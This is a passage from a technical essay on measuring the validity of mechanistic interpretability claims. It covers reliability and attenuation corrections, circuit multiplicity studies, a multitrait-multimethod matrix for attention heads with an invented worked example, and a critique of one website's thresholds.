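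König and colleagues take the target outcome as given, without examining whether it captures the construct. The condition can therefore show whether few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference are interchangeable, but not which of them should be called "in-context learning".

Many studies need only the weaker condition that the two measures rank the components in the same order. This is enough for choosing which heads to examine more closely. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) used a fast approximation to estimate the effect of ablating each of 1,600 heads, then ablated only the 40 highest-ranked ones exactly. The approximation had a correlation of 0.36 with the exact effects, and its top 20 heads had 48% of the total effect of the true top 20. The paper calls it "a screen, not a measurement". Much of the error came from code that left out each head's influence through later attention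 layers. Among heads with effects above the noise, the correlation was 0.47 with that code and 0.85 once those paths were included.

Matching rankings are not enough to support a claim about amounts, such as that some heads account for most of a capability. In Zhang and Nanda's patching of GPT-2 XL, for example, two measures agreed on which tokens mattered most but not on how much they mattered. Matching rankings are also not enough to show that a component has no effect, because a ranking has no zero point.

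However, requiring the same order across all heads can be too strict. Most heads have effects close to zero, and their order is largely random. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared attributions from two runs of GPT-4o. The scores correlated at 0.953 but their ranks only at 0.869, because the order of the many near-zero attributions was not reproducible. A fairer test would compare only the heads whose effects clearly exceed the noise.

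### Papers that leave their causal assumptions unstated

Even a fully specified claim depends on what economists call identification assumptions, the conditions under which a result establishes the cause that a researcher claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the components found must account for all the causal pathways, patching must not switch on dormant parallel circuits, and the measure must reflect the property of interest. A disagreement between measures puts the third assumption in doubt.

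Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers to see whether they stated such assumptions. None had a section for them, six discussed them in part, and four didn't mention them explicitly. No paper included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false. Five used a validation score, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's output, to support a causal claim without saying what else the claim required. Three more did so in part.

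The ten papers were selected deliberately, and only one person coded them. Lin and Liu therefore ran a second audit of 30 papers with two coders. Neither coder found a section on identification assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 papers used a validation score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.26.

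The count of zero out of 30 is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and so could not have seen a section in the body of a paper. The audit of ten papers is better evidence because it covered the main texts. It shows that well-known papers using several methods omitted these assumptions, but it can't show how common the omission is. Lin and Liu accept this limit and argue that their case doesn't depend on the rate, since no causal claim can be evaluated without knowing its assumptions.

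They ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, authors should give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed. For the claim about function vector heads, the list would include the assumption that other heads don't compensate for the ablated ones. It would also include the assumption that accuracy on word pairs reflects learning from examples in general, unless the claim is limited to word pairs.

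### How much disagreement noise can produce

Suppose two measures, each applied to every head in a model, give scores that correlate at only 0.30. The measures may capture different things, or their scores may be so noisy that they couldn't correlate much more strongly even if they measured the same thing. To find out which, researchers need to know the reliability of each measure.

They can estimate it by splitting the prompts into two random halves, scoring every head on each half, and correlating the two sets of scores across heads. This correlation is called split-half reliability. A single split can give an unusually high or low value, so it is better to average over repeated random splits. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used 1,000 random splits of its survey respondents.

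The correlation between halves understates the reliability of the full set of scores, because each half contains only half the prompts. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between halves, then

reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

The formula follows from how averaging reduces noise. Suppose that within each half, real differences between heads contribute a variance of 3 and noise contributes a variance of 4. The halves share only the real differences, so they correlate at 3/(3 + 4), or 0.43. Averaging the two halves leaves the real variance at 3 but cuts the noise variance to 2. The reliability of the average is therefore 3/(3 + 2), or 0.60, which matches the formula.

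Noise in either measure pulls the correlation between them towards zero, an effect called attenuation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which studies how irrelevant context changes models' answers, gives the relationship as

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for attenuation. If the two measures of the heads have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, that square root is about 0.55, so we would expect the measures to correlate at only about 0.55 even if they had the same target. The observed correlation of 0.30 corrects to 0.30 / 0.55, which is also about 0.55, but only because 0.6 × 0.5 happens to be 0.30. Noise therefore explains a good part of the disagreement, but the corrected correlation is still far from 1. If the reliabilities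 were 0.4 and 0.3, the same observed correlation would correct to 0.87, leaving little disagreement to explain.

The correction also widens the confidence interval. In a model with 144 heads, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.44, treating the heads as independent. Dividing both ends by 0.55 gives 0.26 to 0.81, without accounting for any error in the reliabilities. Both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations, and they require the noise in one measure to be unrelated to the noise in the other. If both measures use the same prompts, an unusual prompt can shift a head's two scores together and raise the observed correlation, which the correction then raises further. Computing the two measures on separate prompts avoids this.

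In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) applied these ideas to real attention heads. They removed the part of each head's output that points in the same direction as what the head reads from the current token, and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this on two halves of the data, with 64 documents in each. The effects on the two halves correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.53 in Pythia-410M and 0.42 in Pythia-160M. A single-head effect that is easy to measure in one model can be mostly noise in another of similar size.

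They then tested whether the effect was larger for heads whose output was already closely aligned with that direction. In Pythia-160M the correlation was 0.149, or 0.231 after they corrected it for unreliability, though they warn that the result is only a diagnostic. The corrected value is probably too high, because they averaged the scores over both halves but used reliabilities that apply to one half. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula before correcting raises the reliability of the effect from 0.42 to 0.59 and lowers the corrected correlation to about 0.19.

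High reliability rules out noise, but it doesn't show what a measure captures. Alam's scores for bias heads had a split-half reliability of about 0.95. In one model, they also correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on response length, which suggested that the heads tracked length. Alam wrote down this prediction and tested it by asking the same questions with four different prompts. When the prompt asked for one short sentence, length explained 1% of the variation in the scores. Across all the answers, the choice of prompt explained 64%. Alam also couldn't confirm that the scores tracked bias, because in the short answers an "unfair" label almost always coincided with the mention of a protected group.

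### How much analysis settings can change the conclusion

Splitting the prompts in half also can't reveal instability that comes from the researcher's choices, since both halves go through the same analysis. In an earlier run on Pythia-160M, Basavaraj and Kumar found a correlation of 0.487 for a related statistic. After they changed several details of the procedure, the correlation was 0.189.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied this kind of instability on a much larger scale. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements if they applied the same circuit discovery tool to the same model with different but defensible settings.

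Mahale tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary. The study combined different discovery methods, types of ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompt wordings and random seeds, taking every option from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the analysis plan and the criteria for success before the main run. One discovery method crashed on the task, which left 15,840 combinations of settings, or specifications. For 8,279 of them, no circuit was acceptable under the rule for choosing a circuit's size, so 7,561 produced a claim.

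A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two specifications picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) was that the model relied on a distributed circuit in early layers, followed by a sparse circuit in late layers (28.5%). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections (edges) that appeared in either circuit.

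The choice of evaluation metric mattered more than any other setting. Pairs of specifications with the same metric gave different statements 59.4% of the time, while pairs with different metrics did so about 81% of the time (calculated from Mahale's counts). Agreeing on a metric would therefore reduce disagreement, but two analysts using the same metric would still disagree more often than not.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the disagreement rate fell from 73.2% to 27.5%. The rate for random circuits of matching sizes was 42.3%, so the discovered circuits are more consistent than random ones. However, the 27.5% is lowered by 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 edges, which all gave the same statement. For each circuit size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the rate was between 34% and 58%.

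The discarded specifications were also unevenly distributed across metrics. Only 0.3% of specifications using comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance the model loses without the circuit, failed to produce a circuit. The failure rate was 63% for a metric based on the model's whole output distribution, 68% for logit difference, and 78% for sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%. The 73.2% comes from this unbalanced set, and a balanced one could have given a higher or lower figure. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run.

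The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that they work differently. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found two circuits in GPT-2 that both solved Mahale's task with 100% accuracy but shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in at least one of them. This overlap of 4.1% is almost the same as Mahale's median. The search penalised overlap, so this pair doesn't show how much working circuits usually differ. But even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with random starting points had only 20 edges in common, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one circuit.

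Disagreement can have causes other than an imperfect search. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (one or the other but not both). The network was small enough that they could check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly.

Circuits can also share their most important edges and still have very low overlap, because overlap counts every edge equally. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* intersected circuits from the penalised searches and found 11 shared edges, which alone solved the task with over 90% accuracy. Just three of them together reached 86.7%. The paper still argues against a single essential core, because it split the task into two versions that differ in the order of the names and found working circuits for each version without any of those three edges.

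A better test is whether a circuit found under one condition also works under another. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models a copying task in which a sequence of words begins to repeat and the model has to predict the next word. In each condition, the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each model and condition produced 75 circuits. The average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across models, and it was slightly higher within a band than between bands. Judged by structure alone, the models seemed to process rare and common words somewhat differently.

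To test this, Makou and colleagues started with a core of edges that appeared under all five conditions. They added the edges that appeared only for one band, such as rare words, and measured how much accuracy rose on rare words and on the other conditions. Their score is

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

A transfer efficiency of 1 means that the edges help equally in every condition, and a score near 0 means that they help only in their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own condition and by 0.733 on the others, which gives a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Scores for the five models ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, so the edges that seemed specific to one band were useful for all bands. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave scores of 0.94 to 0.99.

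To check that the test does not always give high scores, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six, transfer efficiency between the rules averaged −0.056, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

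When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. Evaluating the core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, which can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. Raw accuracy can also mislead. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On the verb task, the gap reversed in four of the five models.

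They also found that edges helped their own band slightly more than the other bands, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when they set the ablated activations to zero, but zeroing them also left the three largest models barely able to do the task, so a small difference would have been hard to detect.

Mahale anticipated the objection that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* might do the same work, and checked whether they answered the same examples correctly. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, with a kappa of 0.015, and Mahale concluded that they were not interchangeable. That conclusion is too strong, because almost a third of the circuits had just ten edges, and circuits that small were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names. Their disagreement is weak evidence about how the model does the task. At the other end of the range,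 accuracy reached 95% and agreement reached 92%, but kappa stayed near zero because it discounts the agreement expected when both circuits are usually right. A transfer test limited to circuits that perform the task well would be more informative.

Researchers can use the same idea when two measures lead to different heads, by ablating each set and recording the damage on both measures. Suppose ablating the heads chosen by few-shot accuracy does 20 percentage points of damage to few-shot accuracy and 0.17 nats to token-loss difference, while ablating those chosen by token-loss difference does 18 points and 0.20 nats. The two sets then affect both outcomes about equally, even though they contain different heads. If the damage is instead 20 points and 0.02 nats for the first set, and 2 points and 0.20 nats for the second, each set matters mainly for the measure used to choose it. Yin and Steinhardt's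 larger models are closer to the second pattern.

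## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix for mechanisms

When each measure selects attention heads that matter mainly for that measure, the two measures may capture different capabilities, or they may capture the same capability but select heads that suit their own procedures. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations by building Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod (MTMM) matrix for attention heads.

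### Four kinds of correlation

"Trait" is Campbell and Fiske's word for a construct. In their design, the researcher measures at least two traits, using the same two or more methods for each. Two traits and two methods give four measures, so each person gets four scores. The researcher then correlates every pair of measures across people. The resulting matrix has four kinds of cell.

| Cell | Campbell and Fiske's name | Example |
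|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) | A shyness questionnaire, taken twice |
| Same trait, different methods | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity value) | A shyness questionnaire and friends' ratings of shyness |
| Different traits, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | A shyness questionnaire and an honesty questionnaire |
| Different traits, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | A shyness questionnaire and friends' ratings of honesty |

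They read the matrix by four criteria:

- **Convergence:** a trait's validity value should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
- **Cross-method comparison:** the validity value should be higher than the correlations between that trait by one method and any other trait by the other method.
- **Same-method comparison:** the validity value should also be higher than the correlations between that trait and other traits when one method measures both.
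- **Pattern:** the traits should relate to each other in the same way whichever methods the researcher uses.

Convergence is evidence of convergent validity, and the other criteria concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske found that published measures often failed the cross-method comparison, even though it looks easy to pass. If a trait fails the same-method comparison, its scores depend more on the measurement method than on the trait they were meant to measure.

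The matrix also shows roughly how large the method effect is. In their made-up example, two traits correlate at 0.51 when the same method measures both, but at 0.22 when different methods measure them. The shared method accounts for the difference of 0.29 if the measures are about equally reliable.

A 1957 study of attitudes shows why a single cell of the matrix can mislead. In interviews, people's attitudes to their father and to their boss correlated at 0.64, which suggests a general attitude to authority. The researchers also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. Interview scores for one attitude correlated with checklist scores for the other at only 0.08 and 0.19, and the interview and checklist scores for attitude to the boss correlated at −0.10. The evidence for a general attitude to authority came only from the interviews.

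Most of the matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected were also disappointing, because methods accounted for more of the variation than traits did. Their best case was a study of 124 clinical psychology students, in which staff, teammates and the students themselves rated 22 traits. Ratings of assertiveness agreed well, with correlations of 0.71 between staff and teammates and 0.46 between teammates and the students themselves. But only 13 of the 22 traits clearly passed the cross-method comparison for all three pairs of raters, so it would be normal for a matrix for attention heads to fail some criteria.

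### From people to attention heads

To transfer the design, researchers replace people with attention heads and traits with capabilities. Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website from 2026 that applies validity theory to claims about circuits, outlines a similar recipe. For ablation scores, the steps are:

1. Choose at least two capabilities.
2. Choose at least two methods that work for all of them.
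3. Ablate each head on its own and record the damage under every combination of capability and method, so that a higher score always means more damage.
4. Repeat this on a second set of prompts to estimate the reliability of each list of scores.
5. Correlate the lists across heads.

In GPT-2 small, measuring two capabilities with two methods gives four lists of 144 scores and six correlations between pairs of lists. Three capabilities and three methods give nine lists and 36 correlations.

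A matrix can only show that a measure of one capability is distinct from measures of the others in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise is easy to tell apart from an interest in art but also needs to be distinguished from leadership. Similarly, a matrix that includes task learning should also include a similar capability such as copying, since few people would confuse task learning with arithmetic. Campbell and Fiske also advise including some traits that should be unrelated. If measures of two unrelated capabilities correlate, the methods are the likely cause.

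Researchers could correlate scores across models or test items instead of heads. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), for example, compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Correlating across models can show whether models that are good at one capability are good at another, but not whether the same heads are responsible. Model size is also a problem, because larger models tend to do better at everything. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes an MTMM framework for evaluating language models, cites a finding that simple statistical models of such data tend to recover size instead of specific capabilities.

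Each case needs a score on every measure, which is a problem when the cases are test items. A translation prompt, for example, can have a loss and an accuracy but usually has no copying score. Test items can therefore be used to check whether two methods agree about one capability, but not to fill the cells that compare capabilities. If the claim is about which heads matter, heads are the right cases to use.

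Ablating certain heads damages almost everything a model does. This general damage raises every correlation in the matrix and is the counterpart, for heads, to model size. Mechanistic Validity's *F04 — Discriminant Validity* warns that an importance score may reflect a generic property, such as the size of a head's weights, instead of the head's role in a task. One remedy is to score each head on an unrelated capability as well, then use that score to remove the general damage statistically before correlating the other scores.

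The choice of heads also affects the correlations. Campbell and Fiske warn that a sample with a restricted range of scores lowers them, and a restriction on some traits but not others is worse. A researcher who keeps only the top 20 heads on one measure restricts the sample in this way. It is safer to correlate across all heads, or at least to use the same heads in every cell.

**Correlation or overlap.** A researcher can compare two lists by correlating the scores or by checking how many heads the top groups share. The usual measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity:

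J(A, B) = heads in both groups / heads in at least one group

Two groups of 20 heads that share ten have a Jaccard similarity of 10/30, or 0.33. Overlap is a suitable measure for claims about which heads belong to a circuit, but it excludes everything below the cut-off. It therefore doesn't show the link between induction scores and function vector scores in Yin and Steinhardt, which a correlation across all heads can detect. Jaccard similarity is also lower when the groups differ in size. If one method selects ten heads and another selects those ten plus 30 more, the similarity is only 0.25.

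A rank correlation uses every head but gives weight to the largely random order of heads with almost no effect. Reporting both numbers takes little extra work, since they come from the same scores.

Agreement between two methods means more if they have little in common. Campbell and Fiske illustrate this with a 1955 study of 125 people in groups. Observers scored 12 kinds of behaviour, such as giving opinions, in free discussion and in role play. For the five kinds that Campbell and Fiske present, the two sets of scores agreed very well. The study also included a projective test, in which people wrote dialogue for pictures of groups. When this test was one of the two methods, only one of the five behaviours passed every cross-method comparison.

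Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science* applies a strict standard of independence to circuits. Two gradient-based methods share the assumption that the model is roughly linear, and two patching methods share assumptions about what an intervention reveals. Under this standard, comparing patching with an analysis of the model's fixed weights is a proper test, but comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is not.

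Loss and accuracy fall well short of this standard if both come from ablating the same heads. They are still useful because the shared procedure should make them agree more, which makes weak agreement between them more striking. Campbell and Fiske point out that overlap between methods raises all the correlations between them, including those for different traits. A researcher can still compare a validity value with its neighbours, but can't rely on its absolute size.

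### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher studies task learning (T) and copying (C) in a model with 144 heads, and measures each by loss (L) and accuracy (A). All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher ablates one head at a time and records four kinds of damage:

- **TL:** the fall in the token-loss difference on ordinary text, which the researcher takes as a measure of task learning
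- **TA:** the fall in few-shot accuracy
- **CL:** the rise in loss on the second half of a repeated random sequence
- **CA:** the fall in the share of repeated tokens that the model predicts correctly

The matrix below shows reliabilities in parentheses and leaves out the upper half, which would repeat the same correlations.

| | TL | CL | TA | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TL** | (0.80) | | | |
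| **CL** | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| **TA** | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.70) | |
| **CA** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | (0.75) |

Task learning has a validity value of 0.20, the correlation between its loss measure (TL) and its accuracy measure (TA). With 144 heads, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.35, so the two measures agree slightly at best. Task learning also fails the cross-method comparison, because TL correlates more strongly with the accuracy measure of copying (CA), at 0.50. It fails the same-method comparison for both measures, because TL correlates at 0.65 with the loss measure of copying (CL) and TA correlates at 0.35 with CA.

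Copying does better, with a validity value of 0.60, above the cross-method correlations of 0.50 and 0.15. It passes the same-method comparison for accuracy (0.60 against 0.35) but fails it for loss (0.60 against 0.65). The loss measure of copying correlates more strongly with the supposed loss measure of task learning than with the accuracy measure of copying, which someone who looked only at the 0.60 would miss.

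The pattern criterion requires at least three capabilities. With only two, as here, each method gives a single correlation between them, so there is no pattern to compare.

Noise doesn't explain these failures. The next table shows each correlation corrected for attenuation, the weakening caused by unreliable scores. For TL and TA, the corrected value is 0.20 / √(0.80 × 0.70), or about 0.27.

| Pair | Kind of cell | Observed | Corrected |
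|---|---|---|---|
| TL and TA | Same capability | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| CL and CA | Same capability | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| TL and CL | Same method | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| TA and CA | Same method | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| TL and CA | Neither | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| TA and CL | Neither | 0.15 | 0.19 |

After the correction, both capabilities fail the same comparisons as before. With 144 independent heads, the gap between 0.20 and 0.50 is too large to plausibly be sampling error, but the gap between 0.60 and 0.65 could easily be. Distinguishing a gap that small from sampling error would take a model with roughly 800 heads. The researcher should conclude that TL does not measure the same thing as TA, but treat copying's failure only as a warning.

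Campbell and Fiske list three possible reasons two methods fail to converge: neither measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. High correlations with a different trait can help identify which reason applies. Here, TL agrees closely with both copying measures, which suggests that it mainly reflects copying.

The matrix is less informative about TA. TA's reliability of 0.70 shows that it measures something fairly consistently, and its low correlation with CL suggests that this is not mainly copying, but nothing else in the matrix confirms that it is task learning. A third method could help, such as the function vector score, which uses patching instead of ablation. If those scores agreed with TA much more than with TL, there would be better grounds for treating few-shot accuracy as the measure of task learning. Completing the matrix would also require a patching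 score for copying.

### Earlier matrices for measures of text and explanations

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied the matrix to measures of machine-written text. Their traits were qualities of a summary, such as coherence and relevance, and different raters could serve as methods. They point out that the matrix can show whether measures share a construct, but that identifying the construct takes theory.

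In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied the multitrait-multimethod matrix to interpretability. A concept-based explanation describes what a model represents internally, such as words for compass directions. They treated a concept as a function that takes a model's activations and returns a number for how active the concept is. Their two main constructs were faithfulness, or how well a concept reflects the model's workings, and readability, or how easily people can understand the concept.

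Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by either removing a concept from the activations or pushing the activations very slightly towards it, then recording the change in the loss, the overall output distribution, or the logit of a particular token. They measured readability by the similarity in meaning among the tokens that most strongly activated the concept (input readability) or that the concept made more likely (output readability).

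The cases in this matrix were concepts. The study sampled 100 individual neurons and 100 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler parts, in the middle layer of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Before building the matrix, Li and colleagues dropped four measures that fell below their reliability standard of 0.9, including a popular score that uses a language model to explain a concept and then predict its activations.

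The remaining faithfulness measures correlated with each other at about 0.5 on average, while correlations between faithfulness and readability measures were 0.0 to 0.3. These are values of Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually lower than Pearson's correlation. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7. Results were similar in other layers and in GPT-2. Faithfulness measures also agreed more when they used the same disturbance or recorded the same change in output, which is consistent with a method effect.

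The low correlations between faithfulness and readability are weaker evidence that the two constructs are distinct than they seem, because the design was not fully crossed. All the faithfulness measures scored a change in the model's output, while all the readability measures scored how similar tokens were in meaning. The two constructs shared no scoring method, so they could not be compared with the method held constant. Their measures might correlate weakly because the constructs differ, because the scoring methods differ, or for both reasons.

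Readability turned out to have two parts. Measures of input readability correlated at less than 0.15 with measures of output readability, and Li and colleagues treated the two as separate constructs. People's ratings support the split, which could otherwise be a way to explain away a failure to converge. The best input measure had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's ratings of input readability and 0.24 with their ratings of output readability. The best output measure had rank correlations of 0.23 with the input ratings and 0.80 with the output ratings.

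### Thresholds and estimates on the Mechanistic Validity site

The most detailed proposal for using the matrix on circuits is Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity*, a page last updated on 16 May 2026. For convergent validity, it requires a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5 between circuits from two different families of methods. It labels values above 0.6 strong, from 0.3 to 0.6 moderate, and below 0.3 weak. Two circuits of equal size must share two thirds of their heads to reach 0.5.

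Fixed thresholds like these don't account for the overlap expected by chance. Random groups of 26 and 24 heads in GPT-2 small would share about 4.3 heads on average, for a Jaccard similarity of about 0.09. Mechanistic Validity's *F — How to Run a Convergence Check* declares a circuit underdetermined if the similarity is below 0.1, which is nearly the same as chance in this case. Two random groups of 20 in a model with 1,024 heads would have a similarity of only about 0.01, so a result of 0.1 would be well above chance. Comparing each result with random groups of the same sizes would be more informative than using a single cut-off for every model.

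Mechanistic Validity defines reliability as the share of variance that reflects real differences. Signal and noise are therefore equal at a reliability of 0.5, as the site's measurement theory page states, and signal still exceeds noise at 0.6. This definition doesn't support the site's claim that a measure below its threshold of 0.7 adds "more noise than signal". The threshold is a reasonable convention, but it needs a different justification.

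The site also gives three estimates of convergence:

| Circuit | Methods compared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right recipient, as in the sentences about John and Mary | Activation patching and a classifier of the model's weights | About 0.67, labelled a project estimate |
| Subject-verb agreement | Analysis of weights and a gradient-based approximation to patching | About 0.0, labelled as observed |
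| Induction heads | Behaviour and structure | "High (qualitative)" |

The first estimate, 0.67, looks more like an illustration than a measurement. Mechanistic Validity derives the same figure on another page from a hypothetical case in which a classifier finds 20 of the 26 heads in the published circuit and four heads outside it. The estimate for induction heads is not a number. Only the result for subject-verb agreement appears to come from an actual comparison, in which the two methods found entirely different components.

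**The formula and the wording.** The *Construct Validity* page also states a version of the matrix's criteria. For a circuit i and methods a and b, it requires

r(ia, ib) > r(ia, jb) for every other circuit j

The right-hand side correlates circuit i under method a with circuit j under method b, so it is the cross-method comparison between different circuits. The accompanying sentence instead describes the same-method comparison, requiring more agreement than between different circuits "measured by the same method". The *Philosophy of Science* page has the same formula and again illustrates it with one method applied to two tasks.

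The difference between the formula and the sentence can change a verdict. In the invented matrix, copying satisfies the formula because 0.60 is higher than both 0.50 and 0.15, but it fails the test in the sentence because the two loss measures correlate at 0.65, which is higher than 0.60.

The formula and the wording do match on the measurement theory page of Mechanistic Validity. That page requires a circuit's validity value to exceed the same-method correlations, and the same-method correlations to exceed those where both circuit and method differ. Campbell and Fiske do not require the second inequality. They treat the gap between these two kinds of correlation as a sign of method effects, so an ideal matrix would have no gap and would fail the site's rule.

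Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on induction heads gives them the site's verdict of "Triangulated" and calls them the strongest mechanistic claim in the field. Part of the support is an MTMM matrix with two traits, "induction" and "non-induction", and two methods. The first method is a copying score, which checks from a head's weights whether attending to a token would raise that token's logit. The second checks whether the head shows the induction pattern of attention on repeated text.

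This matrix contains words where correlations should be. Agreement between the two methods on induction is "High", most of the other cells are "Low", and the cell that compares the two methods on non-induction contains a question mark. Non-induction is also just the absence of induction, so a separation between the two traits follows from the definition and gives no evidence of discriminant validity. The site also cites the clear gap between heads with high and low copying scores, which shows that the score divides heads neatly but not that it is unrelated to other capabilities.

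A larger problem is that the matrix varies only how researchers identify induction heads. The dispute between Olsson and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt is about how to measure in-context learning, which the matrix doesn't include. Its cells would have the same values whether few-shot accuracy depended on induction heads or on function vector heads. The site limits its conclusion to copying on repeated sequences, which Yin and Steinhardt's results don't contradict. But it also describes induction heads as a mechanism that "implements in-context learning", a broader claim than the matrix can support. A matrix that reflected the dispute would need separate measures of task learning and copying, as the invented one has.

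The site's software has a similar gap. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity* describes a script that correlates several circuit-finding methods on one task and reports the result as an "MTMM-style matrix". Because the script uses only one task, it can show convergence but not that the methods would give different answers for a different task.

### Objections to the matrix and a 2026 reply

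Campbell and Fiske set no cut-offs for the criteria and thought summary statistics were neither necessary nor appropriate. Tests in 1959 still needed a lot of improvement, and Campbell and Fiske wanted researchers to use the matrix to find which ones to fix. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) objects that comparing correlations offers no principled threshold for when a difference is large enough. The matrix also requires several measures of each construct, which researchers often don't have.

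Coston instead tests whether an algorithm predicts the outcome it is meant to predict significantly better than one it should not predict. In a university admissions example, the algorithm passed this test for gender but not for race. The test avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it addresses only discriminant validity, so it can't show that two measures of a capability agree.

Psychologists have also tried to replace the criteria with factor models, which divide the variation in each measure into a trait, a method and noise. The version closest to the original idea lets traits correlate with each other and methods correlate with each other. According to Marsh and colleagues, it often fails to reach a solution or gives impossible ones, such as negative variances. This happens even with data simulated to fit the model. Simpler versions are more stable because they restrict what method effects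 can look like, but experts don't agree on which version to use.

Marsh and colleagues return to the original criteria but apply them differently. They measure each combination of trait and method with several items where possible, and use a statistical model to estimate the correlations without measurement error. The model also gives a standard error for each difference between correlations, so researchers can test the criteria formally. Marsh and colleagues apply the criteria to methods in the same way as to traits.

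They tried this on 18,047 eighth-grade students in four countries. The traits were five aspects of motivation and achievement, such as confidence and enjoyment, and the "methods" were five school subjects. This gave 25 measures and 300 correlations. The average correlation for the same trait in different subjects was 0.43. That was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. For mathematics, this second difference was zero. With five traits, they could also test the pattern criterion by checking whether the traits related to each other similarly in each subject. The patterns for different subjects correlated at 0.83 or more.

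Because traits and methods are symmetric, any matrix that groups more by trait must group less by method. For example, students' confidence in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their confidence in physics, and at 0.35 with their wish to do well in mathematics for external rewards. The difference of 0.16 is evidence that the measures group by trait, and equally evidence against their grouping by subject, which is the method here.

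In the invented matrix for heads, the average correlation is 0.40 between measures of the same capability and 0.50 between measures that use the same method. Overall, the scores group more by method (loss or accuracy) than by capability (task learning or copying). A researcher could study this pattern directly by asking why some heads affect the model's probabilities without changing its answers.

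The approach of Marsh and colleagues would transfer fairly directly to attention heads, with separate batches of prompts replacing questionnaire items. The main obstacle is the small number of heads. Other things being equal, standard errors with the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would be about eleven times as large as with 18,047 students. The difference of 0.16 in the students' data had a standard error of 0.015. With 144 heads, the standard error would be about 0.17, too large to distinguish a difference of that size from zero. With the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL, it would be about 0.06. Heads in the same model also affect each other, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Adding prompts would make each head's score more reliable without increasing the number of heads.

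## When reading a concept and intervening on it disagree

Many interpretability claims are about a direction in a model's activations instead of a set of heads. For example, to show that a model represents truthfulness, a researcher can train a probe for it or steer with a truthfulness direction. Probing and steering are very different methods, so a claim has good evidence when both support it. However, the best direction for probing often differs from the best direction for steering, and simple geometry explains part of the difference.

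### Why the best probe may not be the best push

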